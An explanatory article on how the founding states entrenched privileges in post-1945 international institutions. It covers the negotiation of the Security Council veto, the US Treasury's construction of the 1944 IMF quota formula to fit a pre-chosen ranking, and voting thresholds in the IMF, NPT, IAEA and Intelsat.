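# How founding powers entrenched themselves in post-1945 international institutions

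## What is a founding privilege, and how can it outlast the power behind it?

A founding privilege is an advantage in seats, votes, status or management that an international institution's rules or customs give to states present at its creation. The best known is the veto in the United Nations Security Council, which lets any of five states block most decisions. The United States can block the most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with about a sixth of the votes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states hold a legal status that no other state can now acquire. Founders wrote most of these advantages into treaties between 1944 and 1968.

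Power has shifted considerably since then, but the treaties have mostly not changed to match. A privilege is entrenched when the power or contribution that first justified it has shrunk, but it survives because its holders can block its removal. This excludes an advantage that a state keeps because it is still the largest contributor, as well as any advantage that the other members could abolish.

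### The institutions

Delegates of fifty states adopted the Charter of the United Nations at San Francisco on 26 June 1945. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China had prepared the draft in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. The UN Security Council, which now has fifteen members, has primary responsibility for international peace and security, and every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions.

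The IMF and the World Bank came out of a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 and were established at the end of 1945. The IMF lends to governments in financial crisis and monitors its members' economic policies; the Bank finances development in low- and middle-income countries. The United States led their creation, working with European countries, according to *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. The IMF began with 30 members and has 191 today.

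Twelve states led by the United States negotiated the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957. The agency works to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts the material it supervises to military use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no organisation of its own and relies on the IAEA for inspections. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Most of its parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, while those that already had them promise not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts.

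Intelsat was a consortium that owned and ran the first global system of commercial communications satellites. Nineteen countries attended a conference in July 1964, and Intelsat started under temporary rules on 20 August, according to the journal note *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965). The United States led the negotiations. The permanent agreement of INTELSAT (1971) opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and took effect in 1973.

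### Six ways to write in a privilege

The most direct way to entrench a privilege is to name the states that hold it. Article 23 of the United Nations Charter lists the five permanent members of the Security Council, and Article 27 requires their "concurring votes" for every decision that is not procedural. The ten other members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. The list of permanent members still includes "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although the government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991.

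Weighted voting is less conspicuous. The original IMF rules, held in a contemporary printing by the National Library of New Zealand, gave each member 250 votes plus one for every 100,000 dollars of its quota, the assigned share that sets a member's contribution. A country with a quota of 5 million dollars therefore had 300 votes, and one with a quota of 1 billion had 10,250. The richer country paid in 200 times as much and had about 34 times the votes, so the flat 250 reduced the advantage of a large quota but did not remove it. Members have since replaced the flat number with a fixed proportion. Under the amendment in the Irish Statute Book, they share 5.502 percent of all votes equally, and the rest are allocated by quota. With 191 members, the equal part gives each about 0.03 percent of the total.

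A voting threshold can give a member as much power as a large share of the votes. The IMF's Articles of Agreement, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, require "an eighty-five percent majority of the total voting power" for any change in quotas. Only the United States holds more than 15 percent, so it is the only member that can block a change by itself, although the clause names no country and looks like an ordinary safeguard for minorities.

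Founders can also choose a criterion that they already meet. Each year the outgoing Board of Governors of the IAEA designates for the next Board the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. The phrase fit the nuclear powers of the 1950s well, though a state that later builds up a nuclear industry can also qualify. But the sitting Board decides which states qualify, and its members include those that the previous Board designated. Elected members must step down after two years, whereas the Statute doesn't limit how often the Board may designate the same state.

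A cut-off date can close a privileged group to newcomers completely. Article IX in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, the last of the five to qualify, had tested its first bomb in October 1964. India tested in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. The date also determines which parties must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, since the treaty requires this only of non-nuclear-weapon states.

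The remaining device is for founders to reserve the running of the institution for themselves. Article VIII of Intelsat's interim rules, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), made one American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), the manager of the whole system. COMSAT was a private firm that began in February 1963 under an act of Congress, according to its anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978). It drew up the annual budgets, selected most contractors and operated the satellites, under the general policies of a committee in which the United States had 61 percent of the quotas and so of the votes. The equivalent privilege at the IMF and the World Bank rests on custom, not treaty. An American has always been President of the Bank, and a European has always headed the IMF.

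Founders usually combine these devices. The American vote in the IMF would count for little if every decision passed by simple majority, and the 85 percent threshold would give no single member a veto if all members had equal votes.

### How states make and change treaties

The founding documents of all these institutions are treaties, which are written agreements between states under international law. Names such as "charter" or "agreement" normally make no legal difference, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*.

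Joining a treaty usually takes two steps, signature and then ratification. Where a treaty is subject to ratification, as most important ones are, signing shows that the state is willing to proceed and obliges it not to undermine the treaty in the meantime, but does not yet bind the state to the treaty. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that the interval gives states time to win approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass any laws the treaty needs. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

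A state that joins an institution late has to accept the treaty as it stands, including the founders' privileges. Dozens of states that were colonies in 1945 joined the UN on these terms. They could accept a Charter with five permanent Security Council members or stay out.

Changing a treaty is harder than joining it. Unless the treaty says otherwise, an amendment needs the consent of all the parties. Most institutions therefore have an amendment clause that sets out who must agree. Article 108 of the United Nations Charter requires two thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment, and then two thirds of UN members to ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". A permanent member that is outvoted in the General Assembly can therefore still block an amendment by not ratifying it.

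Amendments do pass when they leave the privilege intact. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen and to raise the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, and the change took effect in August 1965, as the United Nations notes in its introduction to the Charter. The permanent members' share of the seats fell from 45 percent to 33 percent, but their veto did not change.

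Even an agreed change can wait years for ratification. IMF members adopted the seventh amendment to the *Articles of Agreement* in December 2010, and it took effect in January 2016. Quota increases also need consent at home, although they do not alter the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) reported that Congress had still not authorised the American part of an increase that the IMF's governors approved in 2023, and that the package could not go ahead without it.

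### The blocking rule

A veto can be written into an institution's rules, as in the Security Council, or it can result from how votes are distributed. Suppose a decision needs a share *q* of all the votes, and one member holds a share *s*. If that member withholds its votes, the others can gather at most 1 − *s*, so the decision fails if 1 − *s* is smaller than *q*, that is, if *s* is larger than 1 − *q*.

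When a decision needs 85 percent of total voting power, as some do at the IMF, a member with more than 15 percent can block it alone. If one member holds 16.5 percent, the others have at most 83.5 percent between them, which is not enough. Because the threshold counts total voting power and not votes cast, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against.

If the same member's share falls from 16.5 to 14 percent, the others hold 86 percent and can pass a decision that requires 85 percent over its objection. The member has lost about a seventh of its votes but all of its veto. It can still block a decision with a partner that holds a little more than 1 percent, but it has to find that partner each time, whereas before the others needed its consent. This is why a state may calmly give up votes for decades and then refuse to give up the next one. A member whose share is shrinking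 can also keep its veto by having the threshold raised, as the United States has done.

The United States held 16.49 percent of IMF votes in December 2025. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) calculates what would happen if members redistributed all quotas strictly by the IMF formula they agreed in 2008. The United States would drop to 13.99 percent and lose its veto. China would rise from 6.08 percent to 13.84 percent, also too little to block alone. The paper calls the idea a "non-starter" and treats a reform as politically feasible only if the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes and China does not gain one.

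A blocking share lets a member stop decisions but not force them through. Most day-to-day IMF business, such as approving a loan programme, needs only a simple majority, so the United States can be outvoted. Permanent members of the Security Council can also be outvoted on procedural questions, which pass with any nine of the fifteen votes.

### A test for entrenchment

One can tell whether a privilege is entrenched by comparing a state's formal share of power in the institution with its share of the relevant capability, both at the founding and now, and then asking who could change the gap between them. The relevant capability is economic size for the IMF, military and financial weight for the Security Council, nuclear technology for the IAEA, and investment and traffic for Intelsat.

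The clearest figures are for the IMF. Colodenco and colleagues estimate that advanced economies' share of world output fell from 65 percent in the 1980s to just over 40 percent in 2023, yet these countries still hold about 60 percent of the votes. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it has 6 percent of IMF votes. Japan, with 3.5 percent of output, has slightly more votes than China.

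The size of these gaps depends partly on how output is measured. The figures for advanced economies use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country and makes poorer economies look larger. The IMF's formula gives more weight to market exchange rates, which make them look smaller. China's gap remains under either measure, because the 17.7 percent figure is already in current dollars.

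Vote share alone understates American power in the IMF. The United States has fewer votes than its economy would justify. According to the Congressional Research Service, it chose to let its share fall to make room for others and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto. A measure of formal power therefore has to include what a state can block as well as how many votes it casts.

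Whether such a gap is entrenchment or just delay depends on who could close it. The IMF's governors must review quotas at least every five years, so they have regular chances to do so. But any realignment needs 85 percent of the vote, and therefore American consent. In the words of Paulo Nogueira Batista, a former IMF director, "veto power is used to protect veto power". The pace is also slow by design. The guiding principles that the IMF (2026) published in April call for smaller gaps in representation, but also for "avoiding excessive change" in any one member's share in a single review.

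The United States held 16.05 percent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm in April 2026 (World Bank, *United States*, 2026), but the power to protect voting share is more widely held there. When the Bank raises capital, existing shareholders have a pre-emptive right to buy enough new shares to keep their proportion. Vestergaard and Wade point out that this lets any of them veto its own dilution. Japan can use that right against China just as the United States can.

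In Intelsat, by contrast, the most powerful member, the United States, agreed in advance to a date when the others could reopen the terms. The founders' 1964 agreement required the governing committee to report by 1 January 1969 on what should replace the agreement, and required the United States to call a conference on that report within three months.

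## How did five states obtain a veto in the Security Council?

The governments that drafted the United Nations Charter were mainly trying not to repeat the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up in 1920. Every League member had a veto, because Article V of its Covenant required all members present to agree to nearly every decision, both in the Assembly, where all members sat, and in the smaller Council. Robert James's *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2023) counts up to 15 possible vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, China asked for collective action, but Japan vetoed the resolution condemning the invasion.

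The United States Senate refused to consent to the League Covenant, even though the United States would have had a veto in the Council, and the country never joined. Article X committed every member to defend the territory and independence of all the others. That duty did not depend on a vote, so a veto gave no protection against it. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge warned that the duty would take the power to declare war away from Congress.

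According to James, the wartime leaders drew several lessons from this record. The League had too many vetoes, no military force at its command and no support from the American economy. It had also given Stalin a grievance by expelling the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. The drafters of the Charter kept the veto but confined it to the states whose armies the new organisation would need.

### The American plan of December 1943

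Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, sent President Roosevelt a plan for the new organisation on 29 December 1943 (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, 1943). Under the plan, the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China would sit on an Executive Council with "indeterminate tenure", alongside members elected each year. In one variant, the four would be the only members.

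The drafters had not settled how the Council should decide to use force against an aggressor. Their main text required all four powers to agree. An alternative in brackets required only three, so no great power could have blocked action alone, and the drafters left open whether the outvoted power would have to take part or only refrain from obstructing. They had decided, however, that a state directly involved in a dispute would not have its vote counted, even if it was a great power.

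Roosevelt gave the plan his general approval on 3 February 1944. It already let each of the four powers block any change to the Council's permanent membership, so the veto over reform began at the same time as the veto over force.

### The quarrel over voting in one's own dispute

The four powers negotiated at Dumbarton Oaks from August to October 1944. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and would not meet with China, so the Americans and British talked to the Soviet delegation first and to the Chinese afterwards. The leaders of all four wanted a veto, but they disagreed about whether it should apply when a permanent member was a party to the dispute.

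Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation, described the deadlock in his *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* (1944). The Soviet delegation insisted that a permanent member should be able to veto any non-procedural decision on a dispute to which it was a party, including whether the Council could consider the dispute. The British held that no party to a dispute should vote on it, and the Americans took a similar position.

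That September, Roosevelt tried to persuade the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, by citing an American tradition that a husband and wife in trouble could state their case but never vote on it (*Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*). He also warned that the Senate would find the Soviet proposal hard to accept. In *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, Stalin (1944) replied that the four powers had to be unanimous on all questions, "including those which directly relate to one of these nations", and that the Soviet Union could not ignore "certain absurd prejudices" against it.

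James attributes the difference to the support each side could expect in the Council. The Americans and British would have friends there and could safely give up a vote now and then, whereas the Soviet Union would start with no friends.

Jan Smuts, the prime minister of South Africa, at first thought the Soviet demand absurd but then advised accepting it. Churchill (1944) passed on his telegram in *The British Prime Minister (Churchill) to President Roosevelt*. Smuts feared that Russia, if left outside, would become the centre of a rival group and a third world war would follow. He reasoned that a veto would at worst prevent useful action, but would also let Britain and the United States block Russian plans. The talks ended without agreement, and in October the four governments published their proposals with a note that they were still considering the voting procedure.

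Officials had sketched a compromise in September, and Roosevelt sent a version of it to Stalin and Churchill on 5 December. A party to a dispute would abstain while the Council sought a peaceful settlement, but every permanent member could veto sanctions or force, even in its own case. Stalin refused on 27 December. By then, Roosevelt himself was having second thoughts about abstention. According to a memorandum of 8 January 1945 that James cites, he worried that the Council might take up a controversy between the United States and Mexico in which the United States had no vote.

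By this time the disagreement had narrowed. In *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State (Pasvolsky)*, Leo Pasvolsky (1945), who ran the drafting in the State Department, records a talk with Gromyko on 11 January. He told Gromyko that the United States now accepted unanimity whenever the Council took action. It wanted a great power to abstain only when it was a party to a dispute and the Council was investigating that dispute, calling on the parties to settle it, or recommending a way to do so. Gromyko replied that the first decision, whether a dispute might threaten peace, was so important that a split over it would break the unity of the great powers. Pasvolsky said that no voting rule could hide such a split. Gromyko then suggested, as a personal idea, that the Council might discuss anything freely but decide nothing without all the permanent members.

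The three leaders settled the question at Yalta in February. According to the American minutes, reproduced in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, Churchill used Hong Kong, then a British colony, to explain why the formula was safe. If China asked for the colony back, neither China nor Britain could vote on how to settle the matter, but Britain could veto any action against itself. Stalin objected that China would want a decision, not just a chance to give its opinion. He also recalled that Britain and France had turned world opinion against the Soviet Union when the League expelled it in 1939.

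When Stalin asked what had changed in the proposal since December, Roosevelt said nothing significant had. The next day, in February, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted it. *Bohlen Minutes* (Bohlen, 1945) records him saying that the American report and Churchill's remarks had made the issue clear, and that the proposals fully protected the unity of the great powers. Stalin's government had refused nearly the same text in December, which makes it harder to tell which of its other refusals were final.

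### The small states at San Francisco

The conference to adopt the Charter opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945. The smaller states had taken no part in drafting the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, and they put forward hundreds of amendments. Their most active spokesman was Herbert Vere Evatt of Australia. According to Moreen Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, he regarded the proposals as a draft for discussion, but the great powers did not.

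Evatt proposed that defeating a motion should take three vetoes or, alternatively, that a vetoed matter could pass to the regional organisation concerned. He accepted that states which would have to do the fighting should be able to refuse it, but he opposed the rest of the veto power, saying "What we object to is a veto on a talking match."

On 22 May the smaller states handed the great powers a questionnaire, the 23 Questions, about how the veto would work. The replies exposed a disagreement among the great powers. On 1 June the Soviet side announced that even discussing an issue would need unanimity, as it had maintained at Dumbarton Oaks. The American government had said publicly in March that the veto would not apply to discussion. TIME reported that the United States, Britain, China and France wanted to issue an interpretation that would partly meet the small states' objections, while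 Russia stuck to the letter of the Yalta agreement.

President Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, already had an envoy, Harry Hopkins, in Moscow, mainly to discuss the government of Poland. Hopkins raised the veto with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin asked Molotov what the issue was, called it insignificant and accepted the American position. Gromyko confirmed this in San Francisco the next day. James suggests that Stalin may have felt able to give way because he had already got what he wanted in Poland. Stettinius, by then Secretary of State, believed that there would have been no United Nations if Stalin had backed Molotov.

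Evatt won a further concession on 20 June. *The San Francisco Conference* (2020) reports that the five great powers agreed to let the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter.

The great powers would not go further. Senator Tom Connally, a Texas Democrat on the American delegation, told the other delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. By his own account, he then ripped up a copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. On another occasion he said the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia. The great powers thus had an outside option, something they could do without the organisation, and the small states had nothing comparable.

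The committee approved the veto in June by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Colombia and Cuba voted against. Charles Webster, a British participant, later suggested that the small states' campaign may have backfired by leading the great powers to assert the veto more strongly.

### What Article 27 requires

The Yalta formula became Article 27 of the Charter almost word for word. Every decision needs the same number of votes, but the kind of decision determines whether those must include the permanent members' votes.

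| Kind of decision | Can one permanent member block it? | Must a party to the dispute abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as when and where the Council meets | No | No |
| Peaceful settlement, such as recommending how the parties should resolve a dispute | Yes, unless it is a party | Yes |
| Enforcement, such as ordering sanctions or the use of force | Yes, even in its own case | No |
| Recommending that the Assembly admit or expel a member, or appoint a Secretary-General | Yes | No |

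The duty to abstain covers only Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, and one paragraph of Article 52, on settling local disputes through regional bodies. The Council can therefore recommend how a permanent member should settle a dispute over that member's objection, but the member can veto any measure to make it comply, as Churchill had explained using Hong Kong as an example.

Article 27 refers to the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which sounds as though all five must vote in favour. James notes that commentators in 1945 and 1946 either regarded the point as open or assumed that an absence or abstention would defeat a motion. In practice the Council has treated only a negative vote as a veto, and the International Court of Justice described that reading in 1971 as generally accepted. Because an absence did not count as a veto, the Council could pass resolutions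 on the Korean War in 1950 while the Soviet Union was boycotting it for not giving China's seat to the Communist government.

The Charter does not say who decides whether a question is procedural. When the small states asked about this in Question 19, the sponsoring governments answered that the problem would seldom arise, but that if it did, the decision would itself be open to a veto. A permanent member could use one veto to have a question classed as substantive and a second to defeat it, a tactic known as the double veto. James remarks that the small states might have done better not to ask. The Council has not voted since 1959 on whether a question is procedural, so the double veto has mattered little in recent decades.

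Smaller states also lost the individual veto they had held in the League. The Chinese delegation had the sponsors' draft statement on voting changed to read that non-permanent members "individually would have no 'veto'", according to the Office of the Historian. Elected members could still block a decision together. The Council of 1945 had six of them, and if five withheld their votes, only six votes remained, one short of the seven needed. Today seven of the ten elected members can block a decision in the same way, while a permanent member can do so alone.

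### Why there were five vetoes

The League's Council was also designed with five permanent members, but the Charter's five came from separate bargains. James thinks the United Nations could not have been created with fewer than three vetoes, for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Stalin had at one stage preferred two, without Britain.

China owed its place to the United States, which wanted a counterweight in Asia. At the 1943 Cairo conference, according to the Office of the Historian, China's government endorsed the American plan for an executive body of eleven states with the four powers as its presidium. Stalin still kept China out of the Soviet delegation's talks at Dumbarton Oaks, though by then he too referred to "four leading powers".

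Britain pressed for France to have a permanent seat, as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in continental Europe and as a second colonial empire. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals promised France a seat "in due course", which the delegates understood to mean once the Allies had recognised its government. The Americans also wanted France included because they needed its influence for "selling" the organisation to the smaller powers, according to a delegation note from Yalta reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*.

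France's leaders were torn between leading the smaller states and joining the great powers, and before the San Francisco conference they signalled that they would not take a permanent seat. They changed their minds as Stettinius courted them and as they thought about their colonies. One French diplomat cabled Paris that a veto might sometimes be a grave annoyance but could also stop the Council from "meddling unduly in affairs which are our own". The historian Stephen Schlesinger, whom James quotes, dates the gradual collapse of the campaign against the veto from France's decision to take the seat, because the smaller states lost the one great power that might have spoken for them.

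A sixth veto was also possible, because Roosevelt for a time urged the others to consider Brazil.

### Was the veto the price of entry?

The strongest defence of the veto is that without it there would have been no United Nations, or only one that lacked the states able to keep the peace. The judge Richard Goldstone, whom James quotes, has "no question" that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would otherwise have stayed out. Truman wrote in his memoirs that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate. The Senate had rejected League membership only a generation earlier, and approval still took two thirds of the votes. It approved the Charter, with the veto, by 89 votes to 2. Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on the delegation, was "thrilled" by how conservative the veto was from a nationalist standpoint. Lodge's grandson, by then a senator himself,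 thought his grandfather would have approved.

James accepts that the great powers insisted on a veto, but argues that how many states would hold it, which ones, and what it would cover remained open until late in the negotiations. He thinks historians have made the outcome look more inevitable than it was. The two positions can be reconciled by separating the existence of the veto from these details.

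The United States and the Soviet Union would very probably have refused to join the United Nations without a veto over enforcement. The veto met the objection that had defeated the League in the Senate, because no American soldier would have to fight on the Council's orders unless the United States agreed. Connally argued that a country providing most of the resources and manpower should keep the right to say no. James thinks the Americans might have managed without a veto, given a special majority and a Council full of friends, and officials did consider a three-out-of-four alternative in 1943. But the Charter needed senators' approval, and an arrangement that was safe for the United States might not have won it.

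It is less certain that either state required a veto over enforcement in its own case. Roosevelt told Gromyko in 1944 that the Senate would have trouble with the Soviet proposal, so the Senate can hardly have been demanding this veto from the start. Stalin did demand it and never gave it up. But he also refused the December formula before accepting it, and his government dropped its claim to a veto over discussion within a week. The Americans stopped pressing him on enforcement in December 1944, so nobody found out whether he would have yielded on that too.

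Soviet leaders joined the United Nations without a veto over discussion or over peaceful settlement in their own disputes, so neither was a condition of their joining. Stettinius even thought that insisting on a veto over discussion would have wrecked the conference.

France had been ready to do without a permanent seat, so its veto was not a condition of its joining either. China's case is harder to judge, but its government had less power to hold up the Charter than the other three sponsors, and American policy explains its seat better than any threat to stay away. Britain and the United States chose France and China to create the balance of power they wanted in Europe and Asia, and their choice has bound every later member.

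Smuts argued for accepting Stalin's demand for unanimity among the great powers, but only for the years immediately after the war. He thought they could review the rule once they trusted one another. Article 27 contains no time limit, and the Charter's amendment clause lets any of the five permanent members block an amendment adding one.

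## How were the IMF quotas of 1944 fitted to a ranking chosen in advance?

The US Treasury settled the order of the largest IMF quotas before anyone wrote the formula that was supposed to show how large each quota should be. A member's quota set most of its votes, so the formula made the great powers' advantage appear to come from a calculation. In the Security Council, by contrast, they defended their veto openly.

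Harry Dexter White, who directed monetary research at the Treasury, was the main author of the American plan for the Fund. In mid-April 1943, shortly after the plan became public, he called in Raymond Mikesell, a Treasury economist. Mikesell described the meeting half a century later in a memoir that *Rethinking the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Mirakhor and Zaidi, 2006) quotes at length.

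White asked for a formula based on each country's gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade. He left the weights to Mikesell but told him what the results should be. The United States was to have about 2.9 billion dollars, Britain with its colonies about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. The quotas should total about 10 billion. Mikesell wrote that White's main concern was for the four military allies to have the largest quotas, in an order agreed by the president and the secretary of state. The same four states appeared in Cordell Hull's plan for the Security Council that December. Mikesell was surprised that White did not mention France, which most people ranked third in economic importance among the Allies, but White said he did not care where France came.

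### The formula

Mikesell produced a formula in four days, including a weekend, with a desk calculator:

Q = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

Q is the quota. The IMF's *Alternative Quota Formulas* (2001) explains the purpose of each of the other terms.

| Term | Meaning | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | National income in 1940 | 2% | Size of the economy and ability to contribute |
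| R | Gold and dollar holdings | 5% | Ability to contribute |
| M | Average imports | 10% | Possible need to borrow |
| V | Largest variation in exports | 10% | Vulnerability to trade shocks |
| X/Y | Average exports, 1935–38, divided by national income | Multiplies the rest | Extra credit for dependence on exports |

Mikesell lists four percentages in his memoir but then writes that the multiplier raised "these three percentages", which leaves unclear whether it applied to all four. The version of the formula the IMF used from the 1960s removes the doubt, because it multiplies all four terms. Its weights on income, reserves and imports are exactly half of Mikesell's.

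The formula combined income and reserves, which measure what a country can pay in, with imports and swings in exports, which measure how much it may need to borrow. A country could therefore earn a large quota by being rich or by being exposed to trade, and the ranking depended on the weight given to each.

In this invented example, country A has a large economy but trades little, and country B has half A's income but trades much more. All figures are in millions of dollars.

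| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Gold and dollar holdings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average imports | 800 | 2,000 |
| Largest variation in exports | 400 | 600 |
| Average exports | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| **Quota under Mikesell's formula** | **598.5** | **612** |
| Quota if income counts 3% instead of 2% | 808.5 | 732 |
| Quota without the multiplier | 570 | 510 |

For A, the four terms come to 400, 50, 80 and 40, or 570 in total. Its exports are 5 percent of its income, so the multiplier raises this to 598.5. For B, the terms add up to only 510, but its exports are 20 percent of its income, so the multiplier raises its quota to 612, ahead of A's. With the same figures for both countries, A would lead by a wide margin if the weight on income were 3 percent, and would also lead if the multiplier were removed.

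Mikesell had much the same problem with Britain and the Soviet Union. Estimates based on those prepared for the quota calculations put Soviet national income at 32 billion dollars and that of Britain and its colonies at 26.4 billion. A formula using only 2 percent of income would have given the Soviet Union 640 million dollars and Britain 528 million, the reverse of White's order. But Britain and its colonies had about ten times as much foreign trade, 8.1 billion dollars in 1937 against 0.8 billion, so a formula that also counted trade could put Britain second.

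Mikesell ran "dozens of trials" with different weights and combinations of trade data. He added the multiplier because it brought the results closer to White's figures. Where he had no data on some of the variables for a country, he made crude estimates. He admitted taking "a certain amount of freedom" with these estimates to reach the predetermined quotas. The result satisfied most of White's objectives.

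The formula's close fit doesn't show that its weights were right. With four adjustable weights, it is generally possible to hit four targets exactly if odd or even negative weights are allowed. Rapkin and Strand's *Reforming the IMF's Weighted Voting System* cites a more general point by Frederick Lister, who studied weighted voting, that small changes in weights and formulas could produce any desired balance of influence among the members.

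### What the delegates heard

White told Mikesell not to reveal the formula, although copies were circulating at Bretton Woods in July 1944. Fred Vinson, the vice-chairman of the American delegation, led the conference's committee on quotas. When its members received the proposed quotas, more than half of those present objected strongly to their own country's figure, and several demanded to know how the Americans had calculated it.

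Vinson, who knew little of the history, asked Mikesell to explain. Mikesell had expected this and gave what he called a rambling twenty-minute seminar on the factors involved, without stating the formula. He tried to make the process look as scientific as he could, but wrote that the delegates "were intelligent enough to know that the process was more political than scientific."

They had good reason to press for larger quotas. A larger quota brought more votes and more credit, since a member could normally draw no more than a quarter of its quota, net, in any twelve months. It also cost less than its size suggested, because members paid only part of it in gold and the rest in their own currency.

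### The quotas of July 1944

The final list followed White's order exactly, although the amounts differed. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Country | White's target, April 1943 | Agreed quota, July 1944 | Share of all quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 2,900 | 2,750 | 31.3% |
| United Kingdom | About half the American quota | 1,300 | 14.8% |
| Soviet Union | Just under the British quota | 1,200 | 13.6% |
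| China | Somewhat less | 550 | 6.3% |
| France | None | 450 | 5.1% |
| India | None | 400 | 4.5% |
| All countries | About 10,000 | 8,800 | 100% |

China kept fourth place, but with less than half the Soviet quota. Liberia and Panama had the smallest quotas, at half a million dollars each.

The American delegation discussed these rankings internally on 1–3 July, according to minutes quoted by the Bretton Woods Committee (2024), a group that supports the IMF and the World Bank. The Soviet Union wanted 10 percent "or some such amount", and one speaker was willing to give it a much larger quota than it "would otherwise be entitled" to because it was necessary to winning the war. The minutes also record the view that it would be foolish on trade alone to give China more than India, but that the United States had to keep China happy to beat Japan. China and the Soviet Union were also expected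 to matter more than India or France after the war.

By a rough calculation from the income and trade figures above, counting every trade term as generously as possible, the formula gives the Soviet Union about 740 million dollars before gold. To reach its quota of 1,200 million, it would have needed about 9 billion dollars in gold and dollar holdings. *The Bretton Woods Proposals* (Crawford 1945), a pamphlet for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the Soviet Union kept its gold stocks secret and withheld some of the figures even at Bretton Woods, so nobody outside Moscow could check whether it held that much. But the American delegates' own remark suggests that they knew they were going beyond the formula. The concession did not achieve its purpose, since the Soviet Union never ratified the agreement and stayed out of the Fund.

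France, ranked just below China, protested against the size of its own quota and of European quotas in general. Australia, India and Iran also recorded objections to their quotas. Crawford's list of formal reservations includes none about quota size from White's four powers. The list probably understates the discontent, because Keynes, who led the British delegation, persuaded the other delegations to merge most of their specific objections into a general statement that no government had yet committed itself to anything.

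The objectors had little to bargain with. Crawford reported that almost every other government was waiting to see what the United States would do, and the United States would be the largest contributor to both the Fund and the Bank. The Soviet Union and China could offer help in the war, and they got larger quotas than their trade would have justified.

### Cover or compromise?

The formula can be read as cover for a political decision, since White fixed the order first, then asked for the arithmetic and kept it secret. Mirakhor and Zaidi add that the formula cannot be given a clear economic meaning, because its multiplier makes the real weight of income vary with each country's exports. They also quote Roy Harrod, an economist close to Keynes, who wrote of the Bretton Woods debate that "the less public lucidity there is on this matter the better." The substance of the secret soon came out,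 and The Spectator (1947) told its readers that bargaining, rather than any objective criterion, seemed to have fixed the quotas.

The IMF's staff gave a milder account in 2001. They accepted that the weights reflected "preconceived notions" about the size of the Fund and the relative economic size of its members, but they saw the formula as a statistical base that negotiators then adjusted for non-economic reasons until the distribution had wide support.

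The ranking depended on the measure chosen, and each government could find a respectable measure that favoured it. Keynes's rival plan, also published in April 1943, based quotas on the value of each country's foreign trade. On the 1937 figures, that would have put Britain and its colonies first, ahead of the United States, whose trade came to 6.4 billion. Ranked by income, the United States came first by a long way and the Soviet Union second.

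A country's quota also determined its contribution, its right to borrow and its votes. Rapkin and Strand apply the economist Jan Tinbergen's principle that a policy needs at least as many instruments as objectives. A single number cannot set all three correctly, because a poor and vulnerable country should contribute little and may need to borrow a lot.

Some compromise was therefore unavoidable, but the delegates bargained over a list of quotas rather than the formula, because the Americans would not officially disclose its weights. The milder account fits best for the forty or so countries to which White had assigned no figure. The formula gave them starting points that nobody had fitted to a target, although Mikesell's estimates may have affected some of these. For the top four, the evidence that politics came first is very direct, since it comes from Mikesell, who did the calculations.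 He wrote his memoir fifty years later, but the ranking he describes matches the one the conference adopted.

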